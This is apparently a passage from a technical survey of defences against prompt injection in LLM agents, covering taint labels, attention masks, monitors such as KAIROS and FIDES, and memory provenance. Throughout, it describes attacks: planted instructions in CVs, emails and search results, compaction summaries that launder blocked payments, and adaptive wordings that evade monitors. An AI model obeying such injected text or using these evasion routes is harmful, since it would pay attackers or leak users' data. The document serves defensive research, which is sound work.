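On model calls from 2,103 groups of related projects, Sightline missed about 1% of the real influences and removed 43.9–65.6% of the inputs that had no influence, 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best competing method. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attacker's call past the integrity policy. It takes 0.12–0.20 seconds per call and can use an open model to analyse the calls of a closed one.

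*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures sensitivity instead of attention. The method adds small random changes to the numbers that represent a stretch of text and estimates how much they shift the probabilities of the model's next token. In one example, an agent screening job applicants obeys an instruction in an applicant's CV to recommend a salary of $200,000. The measured flow into its recommendation was 82 bits from the instruction, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the rest of the context.

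The measure has a precise definition. Let U be the random change, with variance τ, and Y the next token. The information that Y gives about U satisfies

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ).

The matrix M measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. The I inside the determinant is the identity matrix, and the last term shrinks faster than τ as the changes get smaller. Štorek and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

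In tests on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, GIF found nearly all the policy violations and consistently outperformed attention-based methods, including RTBAS. When a small language model made the final decision, GIF performed at least as well as GPT-5.5 judging the cases directly, at as little as 1/81 of the token cost. Measurements on small models also transferred to models up to 200 times larger.

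### Average influence and an attacker's influence

GIF's theorem applies to tiny changes to one fixed prompt. But an attacker can replace the whole email, so text with almost no measured influence may still determine the result.

Xu and colleagues use a model that chooses between two tokens to show that measured sensitivity to an email can be close to zero even when the email determines the choice. The difference between the tokens' scores is 20u, where u depends on the email. When u = 1, the model picks the first token with a probability of about 0.999999998. Lowering u to 0.9 leaves that probability above 0.9999999, so the measured sensitivity is close to zero. Setting u to −1 makes the model equally certain of the second token. Confident choices like this are common. Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to all other tokens in about one in five outputs.

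Faint attention can be misleading in the same way, because a token's attention score depends partly on its content. In another of their constructions, a token gets a weight of about two billionths, but different content in the same place would get nearly all the weight and reverse the output. Xu and colleagues compare this to an implicit flow through a branch that a program did not take. None of the real influences they recorded on Qwen3-8B was this faint, but those inputs came from ordinary projects, not from someone trying to produce such a case.

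Another way to test whether a text affected the reply is to remove it and check whether the reply changes. An attacker can defeat this test by sending the same false invoice twice, because removing either copy leaves the other, so neither appears to matter. When Xu and colleagues tested duplicated content, the removal method scored 54.0–68.8 and Sightline scored 99.0–100.0, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

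Sightline's guarantee is an average over calls that resemble its calibration data, but an attacker's email is not a random draw from that data. Someone with a copy of the tool could try different wordings until one influenced the payment and scored below the threshold, and the 1% limit would not apply to how often such a search succeeds. These measurements can help an investigator find the cause of an action or help a user decide what to check. But if the gate uses them to raise a label, it loses the protection that the lowest-label rule gives against every possible text.

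### Tracing meaning and causes after the event

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's log after the agent has finished. For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint first looks for wording or meaning that came from an untrusted source, so it can recognise a paraphrase. If it finds none, it tests whether the agent would still have taken the action with the source removed or replaced by neutral text.

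In one example, an agent searches the web for material and would normally run some code next. A poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's results to an outside website first, and the agent follows it. The hostile text changed which tool the agent called, so comparing text would not be enough to explain the call. Replacing the search result with neutral text reveals the cause.

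Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they built across 20 agent frameworks. It found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Its combined score was 0.928 out of 1, against 0.522 for a baseline based on FIDES, which judged flows by labels and known paths between tools. NeuroTaint gives a more useful explanation than a single low label for the whole context, but it offers no guarantee and cannot stop an action, because it runs after the action has happened. The lowest-label rule would have blocked the submission to the outside website without any analysis, because the search result was in the context.

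### Matching values outside the model

The monitor in *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) works entirely outside the model. It surrounds the virtual machine where the agent runs and sees everything that goes in or out. It keeps a set T of the values that have arrived from trusted sources, and nothing the agent writes can add to T. When the agent attempts an action, the monitor checks the values that determine what the action does, such as a payment's recipient. Each must match a value in T, ignoring capitalization and spaces.

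If the user has typed the landlord's account number, a payment to that account passes this check even after the assistant has read the attacker's email. A payment to the attacker's account fails, as does a payment to a genuine account that appears only in the landlord's email. Kairos holds actions that fail and asks an "oracle", which may be a person or a second language model, whether to release them. Meanwhile, the agent continues where possible, using a temporary copy of its files or a placeholder reply. If the oracle refuses, Kairos discards the held changes.

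A failed match is usually safe for integrity. If the agent reformats an account number, Kairos no longer recognises it and sends the payment to the oracle. The same failure is dangerous for secrecy, because Kairos may not recognise a disguised password on its way out. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise values.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time without protection and 2.7% with Kairos. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks under Kairos, about the same as without it. When Kairos refused every action it could not approve by matching, instead of consulting the oracle, attacks succeeded about as often as with the oracle, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, so much of its usefulness depends on the oracle's judgement. When attackers rewrote their text after failures, 8.8% of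 attacks succeeded with Kairos and 52.4% without protection. The attacks that got past Kairos came in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

Kairos guarantees that no action takes effect outside the virtual machine without its approval, whatever the agent does, provided the monitor, the host computer and the isolation work correctly. It does not guarantee that every action it approves is right. A match shows that a value also came from a trusted source, but not why the agent chose it. If the user's saved payees include a former landlord, a hostile email might persuade the assistant to pay that person, and the account number would match. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that passing on the labels of everything the agent had read would close such gaps, but it would also send nearly every action to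 the oracle once the agent had read any untrusted text.

### When a summary becomes a user message

Labels can also get lost in long sessions. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Under the lowest-label rule, a summary of a conversation that included the attacker's email has level 0. But if the program inserts the summary as a user message, other parts of the system may treat it as level 2.

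Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, observed 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Every compaction placed the summary in a user message. Fei and colleagues then studied the effect on Progent, a defence that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. Progent normally does this once per session, but they had it make a new list for each request because the agent completed only 12% of second tasks with a fixed list, compared with 68% with a new one.

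In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent refuses the transfer because the user only asked a question. The compaction summary then describes the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats this as the user's request and permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

Fei and colleagues varied what Progent received after the first task in 15 banking cases.

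| Text added after the first task | Progent permitted something new | Progent named the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's "Please continue from where we left off" | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Summary as a user message | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The summaries in the last row also contained the attacker's account number, but they had no effect because Progent reads only the user's messages when it writes its list.

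Better summaries help against some attacks. When a summary kept the attacker's account number, Progent named the account in 7 of 230 cases if the summary included a warning word such as "suspicious", and in 349 of 536 if it did not. Leading models usually flag hidden instructions, but they rarely flag a false account number that looks like ordinary data. In another test, the user had already given the correct account for the rent, and a notice from the attacker gave a different one. Working from the summary, Progent allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. It never allowed that payment when it worked from the user's own words.

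Fei and colleagues also prove a limit for any system that has only the text and no record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text the system receives in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. If this distance is 0.1, the system can accept genuine records at most 10 percentage points more often than forged ones. If forged records are indistinguishable from genuine ones, the system must accept both equally often, even with a better summariser.

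They solve this by keeping the user's messages separate. The program attaches a cryptographic code to each message when it arrives and preserves the message word for word through compaction. Before Progent writes its list, a check confirms that Progent has every message from the user, unaltered and in order. If anything is missing, Progent permits no actions. The agent still reads the summary, but the summary no longer determines the agent's permissions.

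In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs with this protection, no attacker's action succeeded. The protection also withstood eight attacks designed to get around it. An attacker may still be able to block actions by interfering with the stored messages. The method also cannot establish that the landlord's account number is genuine if the number isn't in the user's messages.

### Labels in stored memory

Many agents also save notes for later sessions. When an agent rewrites a note, sometimes in entirely new words, the note can lose its connection to an untrusted source. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an agent stores a document's confidential forecast and uses it in a report three days later. A system that checks only the second session would find no sign of the original document.

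Flowsh keeps a label with each file, and Kim and colleagues designed it to discard any label that a command tries to write there. Memory systems need a similar record of which texts went into each note.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives every note a digital signature, a trust label and links to the earlier notes or documents it may derive from. The signature alone is not enough, because an agent that summarises a hostile web page signs the summary as its own work, and that signature is valid. The links connect the summary to the web page.

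Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly the earlier text influenced the new note. The new note takes the lowest trust level among the sources whose link weights exceed a chosen threshold. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted source's label persists through any number of rewrites, as long as every weight in the chain stays above the threshold. If no weight exceeds the threshold, the note counts as trusted.

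The simplest way to set the weights is to give a weight of 1 to everything the agent had just retrieved. This applies the lowest-label rule to memory, and the label survives every rewrite as long as the system records all the sources. The alternatives estimate the weights with a second language model or attention, and can lose the label. If the estimate starts at 0.9 and each further rewrite multiplies it by 0.7, the first five links have weights of 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system trusts the fifth summary, although it still derives from the attacker's page.

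Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of memory attack with scripted agents. Signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. They also tested real models by having an agent summarise a hostile document and use the summary in a later session. GPT-5.3-Codex made the attacker's tool call in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage.

They then looked for ways around their own system and found three that worked at its default settings:

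- The agent saves a note without recording its untrusted source.
- The link to the untrusted source has a low weight, while links to harmless sources have high ones.
- The text goes through so many rewrites that a link falls below the threshold.

Stricter settings stopped all three. One counts any recorded link to an untrusted source, however weak. Another lowers the threshold for notes that have been rewritten several times. The last refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded source. This last setting also blocks a reminder that the user saved directly, since it has no earlier source either. The user would have to confirm the action again or link the reminder to a trusted source.

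## Can the model's own attention be made to respect levels?

Attention may mix any of the inputs into a reply, so a gate outside the model has to give every reply the lowest label in the context. Some researchers have tried to change attention itself so that the model keeps text from different levels apart.

### No read down as an attention mask

Language models already use a mask to stop each token from drawing on later ones. The software replaces the later tokens' scores with minus infinity. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, those tokens get no weight.

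A second mask can enforce "no read down" in the same way. Let Tᵢ be the level of the token at position i, and let sᵢⱼ be the score that position i gives to position j. The software then applies two rules:

- If Tⱼ ≥ Tᵢ, sᵢⱼ stays the same.
- If Tⱼ < Tᵢ, sᵢⱼ becomes −∞.

In the earlier example with three tokens, the user's request had level 2 and the two emails had level 0. If the position that generates the account number has level 2, the request gets a weight of 1 and each email gets a weight of 0. The result is 1, whether the attacker's token has a value of 5 or −5.

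The mask has to cover every layer. Suppose the user types "go ahead" after the assistant has searched the inbox. If one layer let those two words attend to the emails, a later layer could pass that information to the answer, even though the answer never attended to an email directly.

If every layer applies the mask, noninterference follows by induction. Noninterference here means that the state of a position at level n, which is the list of numbers the model holds for it, depends only on tokens at level n or higher.

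1. Before the first layer, a position's state depends only on its own token and its place in the sequence, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose the claim holds after some layer. In the next layer, a position at level n receives information only from positions at level n or higher. Their states depend only on tokens at level n or higher, so the same is true of everything the position receives.
3. The other steps in a layer handle each position separately and add nothing from elsewhere. The claim therefore holds after this layer too, and so on up to the last.

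The proof assumes that the length of each text is fixed. A longer email shifts later tokens to later positions, which could change the output slightly even if nothing attends to the email. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) masked the marked text in ten models. He found that replacing it with other text of the same length changed nothing the models computed elsewhere, but the masked text became "unusable".

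### Which level should the answer have?

A model generates each new token from the state of the last position in the context, so the level of that position determines what information the answer can use.

If the landlord assistant writes from level 2, the mask hides both emails. Apart from the effect of length, this is the same as deleting them beforehand, as the strict rule does. The gate would allow a payment, but the assistant has no account number to pay. If the assistant writes from level 0, it can read the invoice, but its output is also level 0, so the gate refuses the payment.

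A better attention mask would not help, because the payment depends on data in the emails and, under noninterference, level 2 output cannot change with the emails.

A mask could still divide one output into parts with different levels. The assistant could choose the payment tool from a level 2 position and then write the account number from a level 0 position. The attacker could not have influenced the choice of tool but could have supplied the number, so the gate would need some other basis for accepting the number. Two separate model calls would divide the output in the same way.

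### Contextual Integrity Verification

In *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, Gupta (2025) proposed such a mask, called Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV). It ranks sources from the system prompt down through the user, tools and documents to the web. Each token carries a cryptographic code that ties it to its level and position, so an attacker without the secret key cannot change a label undetected. CIV works on existing models without retraining.

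Gupta states a theorem that if token p has lower trust than token q, the input at p cannot affect the final state at q. This is noninterference for integrity, and the proof is an induction over layers, like the one above.

However, the mask printed in the paper works in the opposite direction. It lets position i attend to position j if Tᵢ ≥ Tⱼ, and sets the score to −∞ if Tᵢ < Tⱼ. With the paper's own trust values, the difference appears when the user sends another message after the web page arrives.

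| Position that reads | Text it would read | Printed mask | What the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's later message (80) | Web page (20) | Allows it | Must block it |
| Web page (20) | System prompt (100) | Blocks it | No restriction |

The mask as printed prevents reading up, which is a secrecy rule. It could protect a confidential system prompt, but it lets the web page affect the user's later message, so the theorem is false for this mask. The proof depends on lower-trust tokens getting zero weight at higher-trust positions, which the formula does not ensure. Reversing the inequality would fix the formula.

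This may be more than a misprint, because the paper gives the formula twice in the same direction. CIV also has an optional part that makes sense only with the secrecy mask. It weakens the updates at a position according to how many higher-trust tokens there are, on the grounds that the position may be unable to read them.

Gupta wants to protect secrecy as well as integrity, but a single ranking cannot protect both. If low-trust text must not affect high-trust positions, and high-trust text must not reach low-trust ones, each position can read only its own level. A reply at the user's level then could not follow the system prompt.

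CIV also applies the combination rule to the model's output, so each new token inherits the lowest trust level in its history. Once that history includes a web page, the answer has a trust level of 20. The printed mask would then stop the answer's tokens from attending to the user's request. The corrected mask would let them attend to everything, including an attacker's instructions, and the theorem would not protect the answer. Russinovich likewise notes that CIV lets the model read untrusted text while it writes.

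Gupta tested CIV on Llama-3-8B with 100 prompts from ten families of attack, including instructions planted in web pages, and 246 prompts from an earlier survey. Without protection, the attacks succeeded 54% and 48% of the time, respectively. None succeeded with CIV. On ten kinds of ordinary tasks, such as translation and mathematics, 93.1% of the output tokens matched the original model's. CIV raised the time per response from about 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

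The theorem does not explain these results. The printed mask might stop a user from extracting the system prompt, but neither version of the mask should stop the model from following instructions in a web page that it can read while answering. The paper also describes replacing 20 of the model's layers, although Llama-3-8B has 32 and the proof requires the mask in all of them. The ordinary tasks tested general abilities, so they reveal little about whether the assistant could still use an invoice.

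### Provenance-Aware Transformers

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, modified several small models and then trained them to use the labels. Their Provenance-Aware Transformers have four levels, from most to least trusted:

- the operator's system prompt
- the model's own output
- the user's message and other permitted text
- untrusted text from outside

The model's output keeps its high level no matter what the model has read. This breaks the combination rule, because its summary of the attacker's email would rank above the user's message.

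The first change concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. For a token t from source r, the model adds a second list that represents the source:

x = E(t) + αE′(r)

Training adjusts both the source embedding E′(r) and the multiplier α, which helps to keep later steps from drowning out the source information.

The second change is to attention. The model adds a bias to each score, depending on the source rᵢ of the position that reads and the source rⱼ of the token it reads:

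s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

B is a table of 16 numbers that all layers and heads share. Before the final stage of training, 14 of them are zero and the other two are −δ, where δ is a large positive number. One of these two reduces attention from the model's own output to untrusted text. The other reduces attention from the user's text to untrusted text, since the user's text could otherwise pass the untrusted material on. The system prompt needs no such entry because it comes first and cannot attend to later text.

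Training has two stages. The first uses about 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, questions, mathematics and code to teach the model what the sources mean while preserving its general ability. The second uses 60,200 examples, including 24,079 that contain an injected instruction and teach the model to ignore it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting model with the original and with one that received the training but not the new components. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on LLaMA-3-8B.

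| Attack test | Original model | Training only | Provenance-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, similar to the training data | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GCG, adaptive | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| NeuExe, adaptive | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

In the adaptive tests, the attacker had full access to the model and searched for wording that would defeat it. The paper's text gives a lower figure of 0.87% for NeuExe.

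Training alone was almost enough on attacks similar to the training data, but the new components helped with unfamiliar ones. On Mistral-7B, PI-Attack succeeded 17.8% of the time after training alone and 0.03% with the components. When prompts designed to elicit harmful answers were labelled as untrusted, none succeeded on three models, compared with 8.4% to 41.0% on the original models.

The attention bias provided most of the protection. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in the trained LLaMA model, attacks on the four ordinary test sets succeeded between 67.6% and 89.7% of the time, more often than against the original model.

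A language model measured general usefulness by comparing answers to 805 requests with the original model's answers. A score of 50% means equal quality. LLaMA scored 48.8%, and the other three models scored between 42.7% and 60.9%. Without the first training stage, LLaMA's score fell to 28.7%.

### Who labels the injected sentence?

To make the attack examples for the second stage, the researchers inserted a hostile instruction into a permitted document and labelled only that instruction as untrusted. They knew which text to label because they had inserted it themselves. A program that receives a real email would first have to find the attack. If it could do that reliably, it could delete the attack and would not need a special attention mechanism.

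Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler policy for real use: label all outside content as untrusted unless the system has reason to trust its source. The system then doesn't have to judge the wording, but the model would suppress the landlord's account number too. They acknowledge that their method treats legitimate text labelled untrusted the same way as an attack. Labelling the landlord's whole email as permitted would keep the account number available, but the bias would then have no effect on instructions hidden in it.

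The tests largely avoid this problem. The SEP examples use the same precise labels as the training data. In the test with harmful requests, the attack was at the untrusted level and the ordinary task was elsewhere. The 805 general requests did not test whether the model could use facts from untrusted text. The low attack rates therefore show mainly that the model can ignore text once someone has separated it from the text the task needs.

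### Why a finite bias is not noninterference

Subtracting δ from a token's score multiplies its unnormalized attention weight by e^(−δ), which may be tiny but is never zero.

In the three-token example, subtracting 5 from the scores of both emails reduces the attacker's weight from 0.090 to about 0.0009. But if the attacker found wording that raised the original score from 0 to 8, the weight would be 0.73 even after the subtraction. The attacker could also use more tokens. A thousand attacker tokens, each with an original score of 0, would together get about 48% of the attention.

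A very large δ could make the weights small enough to round to zero, which would have the same effect as a hard mask. Zhang and colleagues do not give a value for δ, and training can change the bias, so their design does not guarantee this. They point out that an attacker cannot change a token's label by rewording the text. However, the wording can still raise the score from which the model subtracts the bias.

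Gupta also tried a softer mask, and 1.2% of attacks succeeded.

A stronger bias also makes the agent less useful. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Heads of Security* using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They reduced attention to all tool results by the same factor in every layer and head, then ran AgentDojo's attacks.

| Attention to tool results, before scaling | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
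|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23.8% | 53.6% |
| 24% of normal | 11.1% | 60.8% |
| 9% of normal | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| 4% of normal | Below 0.4% | 22.6% |

A mild reduction helped with both. At the strongest setting, the agent lost much of the information it needed along with the attacks. It completed only 2.7% of tasks on AgentDyn, a similar benchmark that covers shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks.

Shilov and colleagues got better results by learning a separate set of adjustments for each attention head. Heads have different functions, so one that helps the model follow instructions can attend less to an email while another still copies facts from it. After training, most heads attended less to untrusted text, but some attended more. At one setting, the agent completed 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, and 1.1% of attacks succeeded.

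The method makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. The researchers trained a small language model to write attacks, and up to 97% succeeded against the unprotected model. Up to 10% succeeded against the protected model, or 36% when that model used less reasoning. The researchers also developed an attack that used full access to the model. Breaking half the cases took about three times as much computing power with the protected model as with the unprotected one. With enough computing power, though, the attack succeeded in 90 of 100 cases on one benchmark, compared with 95 for the unprotected model. The lowest-label rule therefore still applies to the output.

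### Earlier ways to separate sources

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, separated training data instead of text in the context. A company might want one coding assistant for all its employees that doesn't reveal code from projects an employee may not see. Training a separate model for every combination of m projects could require 2ᵐ models. The researchers instead trained one small module, called an expert, on each project's data.

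When an employee makes a request, the system selects a few relevant experts from those the employee may use and combines them. The selection must also ignore the forbidden data, or it could leak information about it through an implicit flow. Changing the data behind a forbidden expert then cannot change the answer, which is the property called noninterference.

The system improved a standard measure of text prediction by 38% on Reddit posts and 44–62% on code, compared with models trained only on public data. It added at most 1.9% to the running time when the experts ran in parallel. The same design could exclude experts trained on low-integrity data, but it would not help with the landlord's email, which arrives after training. Tiwari and colleagues rely on ordinary access controls for text in the context.

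In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's over those in outside text. The model may follow a lower-priority instruction if it fits with the higher-priority ones. This works better than a mask for the landlord's invoice, because the assistant can still read the account number. But the model itself has to determine which instructions fit, and no part of the calculation blocks those that don't.

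Later training has made models better at this. *IH-Challenge* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions. The model then resisted attacks it had not seen in training, including fake system messages. It also did better on a test for unnecessary refusals, where its score rose from 0.79 to 1.00. But Shilov and colleagues generated attacks that succeeded up to 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had also trained to follow an instruction hierarchy.

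*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the same token different embeddings depending on whether it appears in an instruction or in data. It splits a data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). As in the other schemes, the surrounding program has to decide which text is instruction and which is data.

After ordinary training that included no attacks, six small models became better at separating instructions from data. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks hidden in text, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The rotation marks which tokens are data but doesn't limit how they can influence the answer.

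Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges and left longer conversations for later work. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the agent completed only about 10% of its tasks because it could no longer call tools properly.

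## How can an agent use low-integrity text without being lowered by it?

Text lowers an agent's level only when it enters the context, and an agent can use text without putting it there. The program around the model can store an email in a variable and use a separate model call to look for the account number in it. The planner, the part of the agent that decides which tools to call, then works with the variable's name, so it keeps its level.

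### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into three parts:

- A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.
- A controller, which is ordinary code, runs the tools, stores the results and carries them between the two models.

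Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller inserts the summary before showing the reply to the user.

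The model that reads the email has no tools, and a separate model handles the tools without ever reading the email. A hostile email can therefore still spoil the summary, but it can't make the assistant delete the inbox.

The controller must not pass the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, since that text could repeat the attacker's instructions. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories and the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it on.

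Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also trick the user with a summary that includes instructions to paste a block of scrambled text into a website to see a funny picture, when the text contains the user's private data.

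### Hiding results in FIDES

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, adds labels to this pattern. The labels let it hide only the text that would lower its level, and they let the gate treat the parts of a tool call differently.

1. A tool returns a result, such as a list of emails. FIDES compares the label of each part with the level of the context.
2. Parts at or above that level stay visible. FIDES moves each lower part into a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
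3. The context keeps its level, because the planner has not read the hidden parts.
4. The planner requests its next tool call and may use a variable's name as one of the inputs.
5. FIDES replaces the name with the stored text and its label. The gate then checks the call, and the tool runs if the call passes.

In the basic taint-tracking loop, the choice of tool and all of the tool's inputs have the same label. In FIDES, the planner's choice of tool may be at level 2 while an input to that tool is at level 0. The rule for a messaging tool could therefore require level 2 for the decision to send and for the recipient, but accept a message body from a web search.

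When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can either reveal the text, which lowers the context to the text's level, or ask a quarantined model a question about the text. The answer goes into a new variable with the lowest label among the context and the variables the question used.

Hiding text does not hide everything about it. In one test task, the user asks an agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. A simpler version of FIDES, without the quarantined model, hid the channel names and the messages, but the planner could still count the hidden messages in each channel. It found an empty channel and passed the channel's hidden name to the tool that adds people. Anyone who could post in that channel could have changed the outcome with a single message, whatever it said.

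### Questions with limited answers

Some plans depend on what the hidden text says. For the earlier task of creating a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request, FIDES can proceed as follows:

1. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and allows only yes or no as an answer.
2. The planner reveals that answer.
3. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, which stay in a variable.
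4. The planner passes the variable to the calendar tool.

The planner has now read something that came from level 0 text, so its level would normally fall to 0. FIDES deals with this by adding a type to each label. The types, ordered from least to most information they can carry, are yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, and free text. When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps the lower level and the type that can carry more information. A developer can then write a rule that lets a consequential action depend on a level 0 yes or no, but not on level 0 free text.

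The rule relies on the answer having the stated type. FIDES's design enforces this with constrained decoding, which stops the model from producing any token that doesn't fit the required form. Costa and colleagues left it out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

Willison describes a related design for an agent that must find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounting department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and reports only whether that file is relevant. A hostile file can cause its own sub-agent to report it as relevant, but its text never reaches the sub-agents that judge the other files.

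### How many answers does it take to choose an account?

A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits. There are 10¹⁰ possible ten-digit account numbers, so choosing one takes

log₂ 10¹⁰ = 10 × log₂ 10 ≈ 33.2 bits.

Thirty-three yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2³³ numbers, or about 8.6 billion, which is not quite enough. Thirty-four can distinguish about 17.2 billion. Longer lists of options need fewer answers:

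| Type of answer | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for a ten-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 34 |
| Choice from 10 options | 3.3 | 10 |
| Choice from 100 options | 6.6 | 5 |
| Any ten-digit number | 33.2 | 1 |

A planner could find the account number in an email by asking whether it is above 4,999,999,999 and then halving the range with each question. An attacker who controlled the answers would determine the number. The attacker can't make the planner start asking, since the planner has read nothing hostile, but if the gate blocked its direct payment, the planner might try this to finish the job.

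FIDES's labels would not reveal the problem, because 34 level 0 yes-or-no answers combine into the same label as a single one. To limit the total number of bits that each task lets through, a developer would need to keep a separate count.

The number of bits also doesn't measure the harm. One bit is enough to decide whether the assistant pays a bill. If the user has eight saved payees, three bits are enough to pick the wrong one, though an attacker could not use them to add a new account.

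### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an agent that used plain taint tracking, with the gate switched on for both. They used two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1. The table's second column gives the share of tasks that a single plan can solve regardless of what the data contains, including tasks that need a quarantined model to summarise or extract something.

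| Setting | One plan is enough | Taint tracking, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Taint tracking, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 95.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 90.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 56.2% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57.1% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than plain taint tracking with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. No attack succeeded against either agent. With the gate switched off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES with GPT-4o, because the planner could then reveal hidden text and act on it.

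Travel was the exception because many of its tools could run at a low level as long as no private data leaked. The plain agent therefore lost little by reading everything, while FIDES still had to use variables. GPT-4o often confused the variables' names or called tools it did not need. The better model made fewer of these mistakes, and newer models would probably make fewer still.

A better model helps less when the right actions depend on what the text says. o1 already completed as many banking tasks as a single plan can solve. Many of the remaining tasks depend on instructions in a file, so the planner has to reveal the text, and it is then no longer allowed to make the payment.

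### The landlord's invoice in FIDES

FIDES could carry out the landlord task with four calls:

1. Search the inbox. FIDES hides the body of each email in a variable.
2. Ask a quarantined model for the landlord's account number, which goes into a variable named "account".
3. Ask a quarantined model for the amount due, which goes into a variable named "amount".
4. Call the payment tool with "account" as the recipient and "amount" as the sum.

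The planner has read neither email, so the payment reaches the gate with three separate labels:

| Part of the payment | What determined it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | The system prompt and the user's request | 2 |
| Recipient | The emails, through the quarantined model | 0 |
| Amount | The emails, through the quarantined model | 0 |

Whether the payment goes ahead depends on which labels the gate checks. In their general description, Costa and colleagues require a high integrity level for a consequential action and all its inputs. In their AgentDojo tests, they checked only the label of the decision to call the payment tool, not the labels of its inputs.

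The looser rule allows the payment. It stops the attacker from making the assistant pay when the user asked only for a summary, but it does not protect the account number. If the attacker's email causes the quarantined model to return the wrong account, the planner pays that account without having read any of the attacker's text. We can learn little about this danger from AgentDojo's results, because the attack in these tests planted instructions for extra tool calls.

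The stricter rule blocks the payment even if the quarantined model has found the right account. The genuine account number and the false one both come from emails, so both have level 0. Dropping the check on the amount would not help, since the rule would still refuse the payment because of the recipient.

A plan that selects emails by sender can reduce the danger. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can verify senders' addresses, so the sender field could have a higher level than the email's body. If the user's contacts include the landlord's address, the planner could use it to find the landlord's email and show the quarantined model only that email. The attacker's email would then not affect the answer unless the attacker had taken over the landlord's mailbox. But the account number would still have level 0, and the gate could not distinguish this plan from one that searched every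 email.

### CaMeL

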